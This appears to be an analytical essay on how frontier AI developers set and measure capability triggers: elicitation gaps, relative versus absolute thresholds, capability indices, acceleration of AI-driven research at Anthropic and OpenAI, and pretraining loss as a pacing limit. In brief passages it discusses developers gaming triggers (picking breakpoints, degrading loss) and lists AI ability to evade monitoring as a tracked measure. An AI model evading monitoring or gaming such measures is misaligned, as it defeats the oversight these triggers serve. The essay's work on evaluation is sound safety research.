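Testers sometimes deliberately leave a gap between a model's score and what it can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute keeps its limit at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their horizons. Better elicitation can thus saturate a test, and a developer may have to choose between a score that is too low and one that no longer separates models.

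*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's report on practices among the large AI companies, recommends that developers use the same techniques on both models when comparing two. When they want to find out whether a model can remove an obstacle to serious harm, it recommends that they try to get the most out of the model, as a capable adversary would. A relative trigger needs both approaches, because testing two models equally but weakly can hide an ability that only the new one has.

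Outsiders usually can't tell how hard a developer tried to bring out a model's full abilities in testing. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods that minimize under-elicitation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compared eight developers' practices and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported methods such as extra computing time, tools and custom scaffolds for particular models released in 2025. It found no mention of such methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, though those companies may have used them without reporting it.

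### Gains after release

A relative trigger doesn't run when somebody finds a better way to use an old model, because there is no new model to test.

GPT-3.5 is an early example of a model whose scores understated what it could do. Researchers built a scaffold called LATS that let the model try several approaches to a programming problem, test its code and learn from failed attempts. With LATS, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt on HumanEval, according to Davidson and colleagues, who estimated that GPT-4 took ten times as much computation to train. Running LATS cost about 80 times as much per problem as asking the model directly, but it required no retraining. A trigger that compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor at release would have missed this gain, which was larger on this benchmark than the gain from moving to GPT-4 with a basic prompt.

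OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, shows that a trigger's failure to fire at release can be weak evidence of a model's limits. METR found that the model did not outperform the best public model it had already evaluated, so a relative trigger based on those results would not have fired. But METR also wrote that it could not confidently set an upper bound on the model's capabilities, because small changes to the scaffold had substantially improved its results and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. After release, other developers got much better programming results from o1-preview with their own scaffolds.

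Later gains have been larger. As described earlier, Claude Opus 5's reported score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 30% to 99.95% with outside software, though the puzzles may not have been comparable. The model whose cybersecurity horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours gained about 2.6 doublings from a larger budget alone. That equals about a year of progress at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, which was one doubling every 4.7 months.

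A model can also change while keeping the same name. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and the later one was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a network called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The gain came from a different version of the model, not from better elicitation. AISI concluded that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases", and a trigger that runs only at a release would have missed this jump.

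The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating test results as valid for a limited time, since techniques often improve quickly after a model comes out. The fixed testing intervals in Anthropic's policy can keep results current if the developer retests old models with new methods instead of testing only the newest model. A developer could also treat the discovery of a better method as a trigger.

### The 2024 exchange about Anthropic's testing

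Anthropic stated in 2024 that it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation in its tests was low, but a critic didn't believe this. In a public discussion of the company's revised policy that October, a member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team clarified that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have pushed them over.

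This is a good reply for an absolute threshold. Suppose the dangerous level is a success rate of 50% and a model scores 10%. The developer then needs only good reason to think that the elicitation gap is less than 40 points, and a rough estimate is enough for that. The staff member also said that the company set its warning score, which staff often called a "yellow line", at the point beyond which they could no longer rule out the dangerous ability. That point should lie below the level at which the ability would definitely be present, which leaves a margin.

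The reply is much weaker for a relative trigger. Suppose the measured score rises from 10% to 12% with the next model. That is a 20% increase, so a 25% trigger doesn't fire. With better testing, the old model might have scored 20% and the new one 30%. Both scores are still well below 50%, so the staff member's argument holds, but the trigger missed a true increase of 50%.

Scores far from the threshold also tend to be low, and a gap of a few points changes the relative rise most when scores are low.

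If a developer treats a missed jump as harmless because the model is far below the threshold, it is relying on the absolute threshold, and the relative trigger adds nothing. Anthropic could defend a miss this way, and the Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that a modest improvement may not need in-depth testing when even a significant measurement error would leave the model far from danger. The Forum also notes that developers may preset a performance increase that requires fuller testing "regardless of perceived distance from thresholds", to catch abilities that appear unexpectedly. A developer with such a rule can't excuse a miss by citing the distance, because the rule exists for cases in which the estimated distance may be wrong.

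### How large a safety margin has to be

An absolute threshold needs a margin that covers the whole elicitation gap, including any better elicitation methods that people discover before the next test. In its example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR (2024) proposed that developers adjust the measured score for further elicitation and scaling before comparing it with the threshold. It considered elicitation good enough if another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance.

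METR gave one conservative bound. If a model's horizon on METR's tasks was under an hour, then storing, using or deploying the model, or building a successor with up to four times the effective compute, seemed unlikely to create a substantial risk of catastrophe (defined as more than 0.1%). METR calculated that horizon differently from the ones it publishes today, but current models are so far past an hour that the bound no longer helps. METR still used the same kind of reasoning in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose certain risks, and it accepted the new model, with an estimated horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, as one such increment.

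Nobody seems to have a reliable general figure for the margin. The factors of 5 to 20 from 2023 are measured in training computation, and AISI's factors of six and seven apply to cybersecurity horizons. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel set out to predict such gains as a possible input to safety policies and warned that their write-up contained a lot of guesswork.

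For a relative trigger, the margin has to cover the difference between the two models' gaps. If the developer wants to catch a true ratio of R, and e₂/e₁ could be as low as q, the trigger has to fire at a measured ratio of R × q. Suppose q is 0.8, so the share of its ability that the new model shows might be only four-fifths of the share the old one showed. To catch a true rise of 25%, the trigger must then fire at a measured ratio of 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, so it would fire whenever the score has not fallen.

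A q of 0.8 is plausible. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, the simple scaffold scored 79% as high as the best one. If a developer had tested its old model with the best scaffold and its new one with the simple scaffold, a 25% trigger would have had no room for error. Testing both models equally thoroughly would raise q, which would probably improve the trigger more than any choice of percentage.

### Extrapolating from computing time

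A developer can estimate part of the gap by testing with several token budgets and extrapolating to larger ones. On cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings.

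Suppose a developer tests two models with up to 8 million tokens but thinks an attacker could afford 64 million, which is three more doublings. The old model scores 25% and gains 2 percentage points per doubling, while the new one scores 30% and gains 4. Extrapolating to 64 million tokens gives scores of 31% and 42%. A trigger set at a 25% relative increase would not fire on the measured scores, which rise by 20%, but would fire on the extrapolated scores, which rise by 35%.

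For an absolute threshold, the margin for computing time is the 12 points that the new model gains. A ratio of two extrapolated scores is less reliable. If each slope could be off by one point per doubling, the old model would score between 28% and 34% and the new one between 39% and 45%, so the relative rise could be anywhere from 15% to 61%.

The lines may also flatten at large token budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on 14 open-ended problems with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. All four kept improving, but the gain from each doubling of tokens eventually shrank. A straight line would therefore tend to overstate the final score. That error is safe for an absolute threshold, but it could make a ratio too high or too low.

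Scores on long tasks can understate what a model can do if the token limit is too low. AISI has a simulated network attack, The Last Ones, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a curve of completed attacks up to 10 million tokens would stay at zero, and extending it would predict zero at any larger limit. AISI also counts how many of the attack's 32 steps a model completes, which shows progress much earlier.

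A flat curve doesn't prove that the gap is small, either. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve nearly flat if it is rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens at the largest budget they tested. This doesn't measure how much better tools, further training or a second try would add. On SWE-bench Pro, nearly doubling the token budget added 0.3 points, while repeated submissions added 14.4.

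Developers can test at the attacker's likely budget when they can afford it. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000 per model, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models.

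## Triggers on the speed of progress

A developer can also compare how fast its models are improving with how fast they used to improve. If each new model has scored about five points more than the last on some scale, and the next one scores ten points more, a trigger set at a doubling of speed fires. Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety thresholds of this kind. They worry that AI systems will take over AI research, and that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone can test or prepare for them.

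Measuring the speed of progress requires a scale that stays useful for years, which rules out most single benchmarks. Two options are METR's time horizons and a capability index.

### How a capability index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. These predict the model's score:

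score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise from there. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 3, for example, a model with a capability of 2.65 would score 74%. The log-odds of the score equal the slope times the gap between capability and difficulty, α(C − D), so on any one benchmark the index is the log-odds scale, shifted and rescaled.

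Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about seven scores per model. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Two models can be compared without having taken the same tests, as long as enough other models link those tests. Some scores came from outside sources that generally did not use the same supporting software for every model, so the index also reflects differences in test setup.

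The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. If you add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, the formula predicts the same scores. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates using the same method, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A developer has to set a trigger on an index in points rather than as a percentage, because the same percentage rise means a different gain in capability on each scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability on the original scale is 1.81, and a 25% rise takes it to 2.26, the level of Claude Opus 4, which came out 11 months later. On Epoch AI's scale, a 25% rise takes Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 130 to 162.5, far above GPT-5.

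A ratio of two speeds doesn't have this problem, because shifting or stretching the scale affects both speeds in the same way. But using the ratio means assuming that a point represents as much ability at 150 as at 130. That assumption comes from the shape of the curve, and nobody has tested it.

### Gaps between successive models

Epoch AI publishes a confidence interval for almost every model on its index. The ranges in the last column below are new calculations that combine the two models' intervals, assuming their errors are independent.

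| Models compared | Index scores | Gap | Range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 126.6 and 130.0 | 3.4 | −1.0 to 11.7 |
| o1 and o3 | 142.3 and 146.8 | 4.5 | 1.2 to 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 143.8 and 149.9 | 6.1 | 1.8 to 10.4 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | 150.3 and 152.0 | 1.8 | −1.8 to 6.9 |
| GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro | 150.3 and 154.0 | 3.7 | 0.7 to 8.4 |

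The intervals for GPT-5.1 (148.8 to 152.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (151.5 to 158.4) overlap slightly, but the range for the gap between them doesn't include zero, so Gemini 3 Pro was probably better. The size of the gap is uncertain, since the top of its range is 12 times the bottom.

The errors in the two models' scores probably aren't independent. If the index misjudges the difficulty of a benchmark that both models were tested on, their scores move together, and the gap between them is more certain than the table suggests. Epoch AI also gives no interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-5, because it uses them to fix the scale, and any error in their scores spreads to all the other models. A developer could find the right range for the gap by resampling the benchmark results and recalculating the gap each time.

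The first row shows a jump from 38% to 64% on Anthropic's internal coding test, which corresponds to 3.4 points on the index. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year on Epoch AI's scale. At that rate, 3.4 points is about three months of progress, and the jump took just under four months. An index averages over many abilities, so a leap in one of them can look like an ordinary release. A developer worried about one dangerous ability shouldn't rely on an index to detect a leap in it.

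### Why speed is harder to measure than level

Take three models released at equal intervals, with index scores x₁, x₂ and x₃. Each score has an independent error with standard error s. Then:

latest rise = x₃ − x₂, with variance 2s²

change in the rise = x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁, with variance 6s²

The middle score counts twice because it ends one rise and starts the next. If it is low by chance, the old rise looks smaller and the new one looks larger. The standard error of the change in speed is √3 (about 1.7) times that of the latest rise.

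A doubling trigger is even less reliable. It fires when x₃ − x₂ is at least twice x₂ − x₁, or equivalently when x₃ − 3x₂ + 2x₁ is at least zero. That expression has a variance of 14s². The next table shows the trigger's false-alarm rate when progress holds steady at 15 points a year and s is 1.5 points, roughly what Epoch AI's intervals imply for the best recent models. These rates are new calculations that assume normally distributed errors.

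| Time between models | Expected rise | False alarms, old speed from one earlier pair | False alarms, old speed known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.5 points | 33% | 12% |
| 4 months | 5 points | 19% | 0.9% |
| 6 months | 7.5 points | 9% | 0.02% |
| 12 months | 15 points | 0.4% | Almost none |

A long record of earlier models removes most of the false alarms, because most false alarms come from noise in the estimate of the earlier speed. A longer record doesn't reduce misses. Like the 20% trigger on a benchmark score, a doubling trigger misses a true doubling half the time in every row.

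To have an 80% chance of catching a doubling in speed, with a 5% false-alarm rate, a developer who knew the old speed exactly would have to wait until the faster progress had added about 5.3 points beyond the old trend. At this pace a doubling adds 1.25 points a month, so the wait would be a little over four months.

Adding test questions can reduce the error in a model's score within a day, but it does less to reduce the error in an estimated rate of progress. Models scatter around the trend partly because of real differences between them, such as size, and even perfect testing wouldn't remove that scatter. The other option is to wait for more data, but waiting is most dangerous when progress is accelerating.

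### How soon an acceleration would show

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and reliably detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. That is faster than the four months above, presumably because a full analysis draws on more than two recent models. It would be a useful warning if it held up in practice, but the simulations had a single, sharp break, and Ho and colleagues note that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

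The best real example is an acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI found that growth in the best index score sped up by 90%, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and dated the break to April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40%, with the break in October 2024. These two estimates of the same acceleration are six months apart, and their sizes differ by a factor of more than two. Epoch AI links the acceleration to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but OpenAI's first, o1-preview, didn't come out until September. The April date could easily be several months off, even though Epoch AI had data up to December 2025.

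Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted later models. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures. The best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. Several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

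The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML, a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers may not have trained their models for those conditions, or there may be too little data to show an acceleration, since the benchmark covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

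The release schedule can also distort a slope. When companies release models more often, the extra data points can look like faster progress in a naive analysis. Epoch AI checked for this by filling in values for the days between releases, and its main conclusions did not change.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of breakpoint

Anthropic has its own version of the index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the two sets, so Anthropic's scores are not comparable with the public ones.

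In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calculated how much progress had sped up, with two different starting points for the faster period:

| Where the break goes | Speed before | Speed after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28 |

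Moving the break by one model, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 a little over two months later, more than doubles the ratio. A trigger set at a doubling fires only with the later break.

The speed before the break hardly changes because it is based on years of data. The speed after the break is based on a handful of models, which span only two months if the later break is used. If that speed depended only on the first and last of these models, an error of two points in the score for Mythos Preview could make the ratio of 4.28 as low as 3.5 or as high as 5.0, and the ratio of 1.86 as low as 1.5 or as high as 2.2.

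Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend line. Opus 4.7 may simply have been a smaller model, so its result doesn't show that Mythos Preview was a fluke. But a rule that measures speed between consecutive releases would have fired for Mythos Preview and not for Opus 4.7.

A developer that picks the breakpoint after looking at the scores will tend to pick the one with the largest change, which raises the false-alarm rate. It could also pick one that keeps the ratio under two so that the trigger doesn't fire. Fixing the comparison periods in advance, such as the last 12 months against the 24 before, prevents both but makes the trigger slower to react.

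### Anthropic's doubling threshold

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases Anthropic's threshold as two conditions. First, the company must observe or expect capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI doing the research, rather than to more computation or other inputs.

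In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

The private version of the report put the speed-up closer to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low but still considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

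No evidence above suggests that anyone can tell 1.97 from 2. The difference is 1.5%, and the analyses of Mythos Preview differed by more than 100%. The public report placed the company below the threshold, but as far as anyone could measure, it was at the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed this early-warning threshold.

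### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

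Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, a range based on judgment rather than a formal confidence interval.

The public part of the evidence is a slope on Anthropic's index:

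| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

If we read the 95% interval as a range of plausible values, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio was above two. This is a new calculation that leaves out the redacted evidence. The interval also covers only the noise within one method. Different methods give estimates ranging from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

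METR gave two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. In the first case, the earlier speed of progress would also be wrong, and so would every ratio that a trigger calculates from it.

One dispute was whether progress had sped up or had just jumped once, with Mythos Preview. A single jump raises the slope of any line drawn through it, but progress then continues at the old speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a single jump could explain the results from the public models alone. He thinks adding Anthropic's unreleased models rules out that explanation and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

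The two explanations can both be partly right. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with other trend lines, and a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted quite well. A doubling trigger would fire if the developer attributed the whole rise to speed and got a slightly higher estimate than METR's, but it would not fire if the developer allowed for the jump. The scores are the same in both cases, and they mean that Anthropic's models had improved a great deal in a year.

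Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, a filing to US securities regulators, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Zinner reports that the company determined the same month that it had met the threshold. The published estimates hardly explain why Anthropic's position changed after August, because they barely differ (1.97 in the private August report and 1.9 in November), but the redacted evidence may explain it.

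### Whether AI caused the speed-up

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. It also reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI's speed-up came in 2024 with its reasoning models, when AI agents were too weak to do much research. Anthropic's came in late 2025 and looks similar, with a roughly straight trend line before and after. So Anthropic may just have made the same improvement in training methods a year later. If he is right,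 Anthropic met the condition about speed but not the one about cause.

A developer could instead estimate how much AI helps its researchers and infer the effect on progress, but this is even less certain. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Mythos Preview, they estimated on average that it made them about four times as productive. The company estimated that this sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two, and that doubling the speed of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold.

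Cotra calculates a far lower figure. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computation, so for AI to double overall progress without extra computation, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, the required increase in labor is the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty in the speed-up, Cotra estimates that doubling progress takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Because good ideas get harder to find, she settles on about 10 times for today, close to the 12-fold help that Anthropic's staff now report.

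Doubling the speed of progress takes a 10-fold or a 40-fold boost to researchers, depending on the model. Under Cotra's assumptions, the fourfold boost from April would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. An index with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is a better guide than a survey to whether a doubling has happened.

### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

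OpenAI's 2025 framework has two alternative tests for its highest level of AI self-improvement. An AI agent that does research at a superhuman level would meet the first. The second requires several months in which a generation's worth of improvement (such as from o1 to o3) takes a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024.

One critic of the threshold argues that a fivefold acceleration might already be within measurement error. The evidence is an estimate by Epoch AI researchers of how long pretraining algorithms take to double in efficiency. Its 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the top is about three times the bottom.

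The numbers don't quite support the criticism. If the old and new speeds had independent errors that large, their ratio would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. A measured speed-up of five would then mean a true one between 2.2 and 11, so some acceleration would be almost certain. The criticism applies much better to Anthropic's threshold, because a measured doubling could reflect anything from a slight slowdown to a speed-up of 4.5.

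The definition is the weaker part of OpenAI's rule. OpenAI doesn't specify a measure of improvement or how many months "several" means. On Epoch AI's index, the step from o1 to o3 was 4.5 points, with a range of 1.2 to 7.7, so the unit OpenAI uses to measure progress is uncertain by a factor of about six. OpenAI could remove most of that uncertainty by choosing an index and a number of points.

Requiring the acceleration to last prevents some false alarms. On two months of data, Anthropic's ratio of 4.28 would have come close to firing a fivefold trigger, and the next model was back on the old trend. But six months at five times the old speed is two and a half years of progress. At 15 points a year, that is 37 points, almost twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A trigger that fires only after six months therefore loses most of its value as a warning.

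### Pretraining loss

If the trouble with an index is noise, a developer might prefer something it can measure almost exactly. Pretraining loss is the leading candidate. It is the average surprise, on text a model has never seen, at each next token:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

N is the number of tokens, and a lower loss means better predictions. The sampling error is tiny because a test text can have millions of tokens. If surprise varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 1, a million independent tokens would give a standard error of 0.001. Tokens in the same document aren't independent, so the real error would be larger, but a developer can reduce it by adding more text.

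In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of the company's models, measured on OpenAI's own code, along with his proposal for common limits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

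Even a fivefold trigger would have fired if applied to loss, but the public indices show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes a possible explanation that METR offered on December 5, in a note that has had less review than its usual reports. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so a better raw model doesn't necessarily gain as much from long reasoning.

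Measuring the break precisely also doesn't show what caused it. The pseudonymous writer gw points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president had described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research arriving together. If so, the sevenfold slope partly reflects a backlog of research being released at once, and it should flatten. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation.

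The most damaging evidence against a trigger on loss alone comes from Kaplan's reply for Anthropic. These are his figures, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's benchmarks. That equals a year of progress at the speed Anthropic measured before Mythos Preview. A trigger based on loss would have missed the entire gain. On Epoch AI's separate index, o1 leads by 14 points, so the gap isn't specific to Anthropic's benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140.

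The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is stronger evidence against using loss, because the model with the lower loss is the weaker one. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.026 lower, more than a year's improvement at OpenAI's old rate, but it scores 12 points lower. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 first, so a developer watching loss would have been alarmed by it and then reassured two months later by o3, the stronger model.

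### A precise measure of the wrong thing

The index, though noisy, is better than loss for measuring how capable a finished model is. Models with the same loss can differ by 15 points on the index, whereas the index's error for a recent frontier model is about three points either way. Adding more benchmarks and models reduces that error, but measuring loss on any amount of extra text would not have let a developer tell o1 from GPT-4o.

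Epoch AI's index is also an imperfect measure of AI progress. It reflects the tests people happened to build, which mostly have checkable answers, and companies train their models to do well on such tests. If the index and METR's time horizons both rise faster because models have become better at that style of task, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that AI progress in general has sped up.

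Loss can instead serve as an early signal, because a developer can measure it before the later stages of training and before anyone has worked out how to get the most from the model. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. A sudden fall in loss is a reason to prepare more thorough tests of whatever the developer builds on that model, though a steady loss doesn't justify skipping them.

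If the measure were used as a limit, a company could also change its training or the format of the test to keep its model's loss high. Kaplan adds that a cap would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming. A model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch anything that blatant, but not necessarily a subtler change.

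Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in force, then use them all at once when it was lifted or broken. They still support the proposal because it would provide more time and other proposals could be added to it. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes but not the values. They think a third party could easily build a shared test text, which would fix this.

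Anthropic wants to track several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures that outsiders could follow: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. AI's share of the research and the division of computing power concern the causes of an acceleration, so tracking them could give warning before it shows in test scores. But how much AI's help speeds up progress is too uncertain for these measures to replace the scores.

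Some limits on the speed of progress avoid the measurement problem. A proposal by Lifland and colleagues would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least, for example, nine months earlier. An auditor would have to check when the model finished training and what it was being used for, but would not have to estimate the rate of progress. The rule would also tighten automatically if progress accelerated. If the pace doubled, a nine-month delay would hold back as much progress as an 18-month delay did before, whether or not anyone had noticed the change.

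## The costs of false alarms and misses

Lowering a test's threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and a developer can reduce both only by improving the measurement.

The next table shows this for the 198-question test from earlier and for a test four times as long. The old model's true rate is 50%. The new model's true rate is either the same or exactly 20% higher, at 60%, and only the increase counts as a real jump. These are new calculations that use the same assumptions as the earlier table for the 20% trigger.

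| Trigger set at a rise of | False alarms, 198 questions | Misses, 198 questions | False alarms, 792 questions | Misses, 792 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31% | 7% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 17% | 17% | 3% | 3% |
| 15% | 8% | 32% | 0.3% | 18% |
| 20% | 4% | 50% | 0.02% | 50% |
| 25% | 1% | 67% | Almost none | 81% |

On the shorter test, moving the trigger from 20% to 10% cuts misses from 50% to 17%, but false alarms rise from 4% to 17%. With the longer test and a trigger at 10%, both rates are 3%. A longer test doesn't help if the trigger is set too high. With a trigger at 25%, it increases misses from 67% to 81%, because a more precise test is more likely to measure a 20% rise as less than 25%.

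Statisticians plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic curve. The horizontal axis is the false-alarm rate, and the vertical axis is the share of real jumps that the trigger catches. Each threshold is one point on the curve, so changing the threshold only moves the trigger along it. A trigger that never fires is at the bottom left, and one that always fires is at the top right. A useless test produces a straight diagonal line between these two points. The better the test, the more the curve bulges toward the top left corner, where the trigger catches every jump and raises no false alarms.

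People disagree about how many false alarms to accept in order to avoid misses, and the choice depends on how much harm each error does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, notes that some stakeholders may be more willing to accept burdensome audits of low-risk companies, and others to accept weak audits of dangerous ones.

### When the developer should act

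Let P be the probability that the jump is real, given everything the developer knows. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. If the developer acts, its expected cost is (1 − P) × C_F. If it doesn't act, its expected cost is P × C_M. It should therefore act when:

P > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the developer should act when a real jump is more likely than not. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability of a real jump is above 1/51, or about 2%. If a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, the developer should wait until that probability is above 67%.

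The cost of a miss, C_M, includes only the harm that acting would have prevented. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, 1% of real jumps lead to one, and acting would prevent half of those catastrophes. C_M is then 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5 units.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm, but its results show that this harm is hard to estimate. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks but warns of important uncertainties in the numbers. For biological weapons, it still lacks expert estimates of how much a model would help at each stage. Any figure for C_M is therefore largely a judgment. A rough figure may still be good enough, since the threshold is 5% if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and 1% if it is 100 times as bad. If a developer publishes its ratio, outsiders can also dispute a specific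 figure.

### What an alarm means when real jumps are rare

P also depends on the base rate, the share of new models in which a change that matters has occurred. Suppose one release in ten has a real jump, and the trigger fires for 80% of those releases and 5% of the others. Out of 100 releases, it fires for 8 of the 10 with a real jump and an average of 4.5 of the other 90, so about 64% of its alarms are correct.

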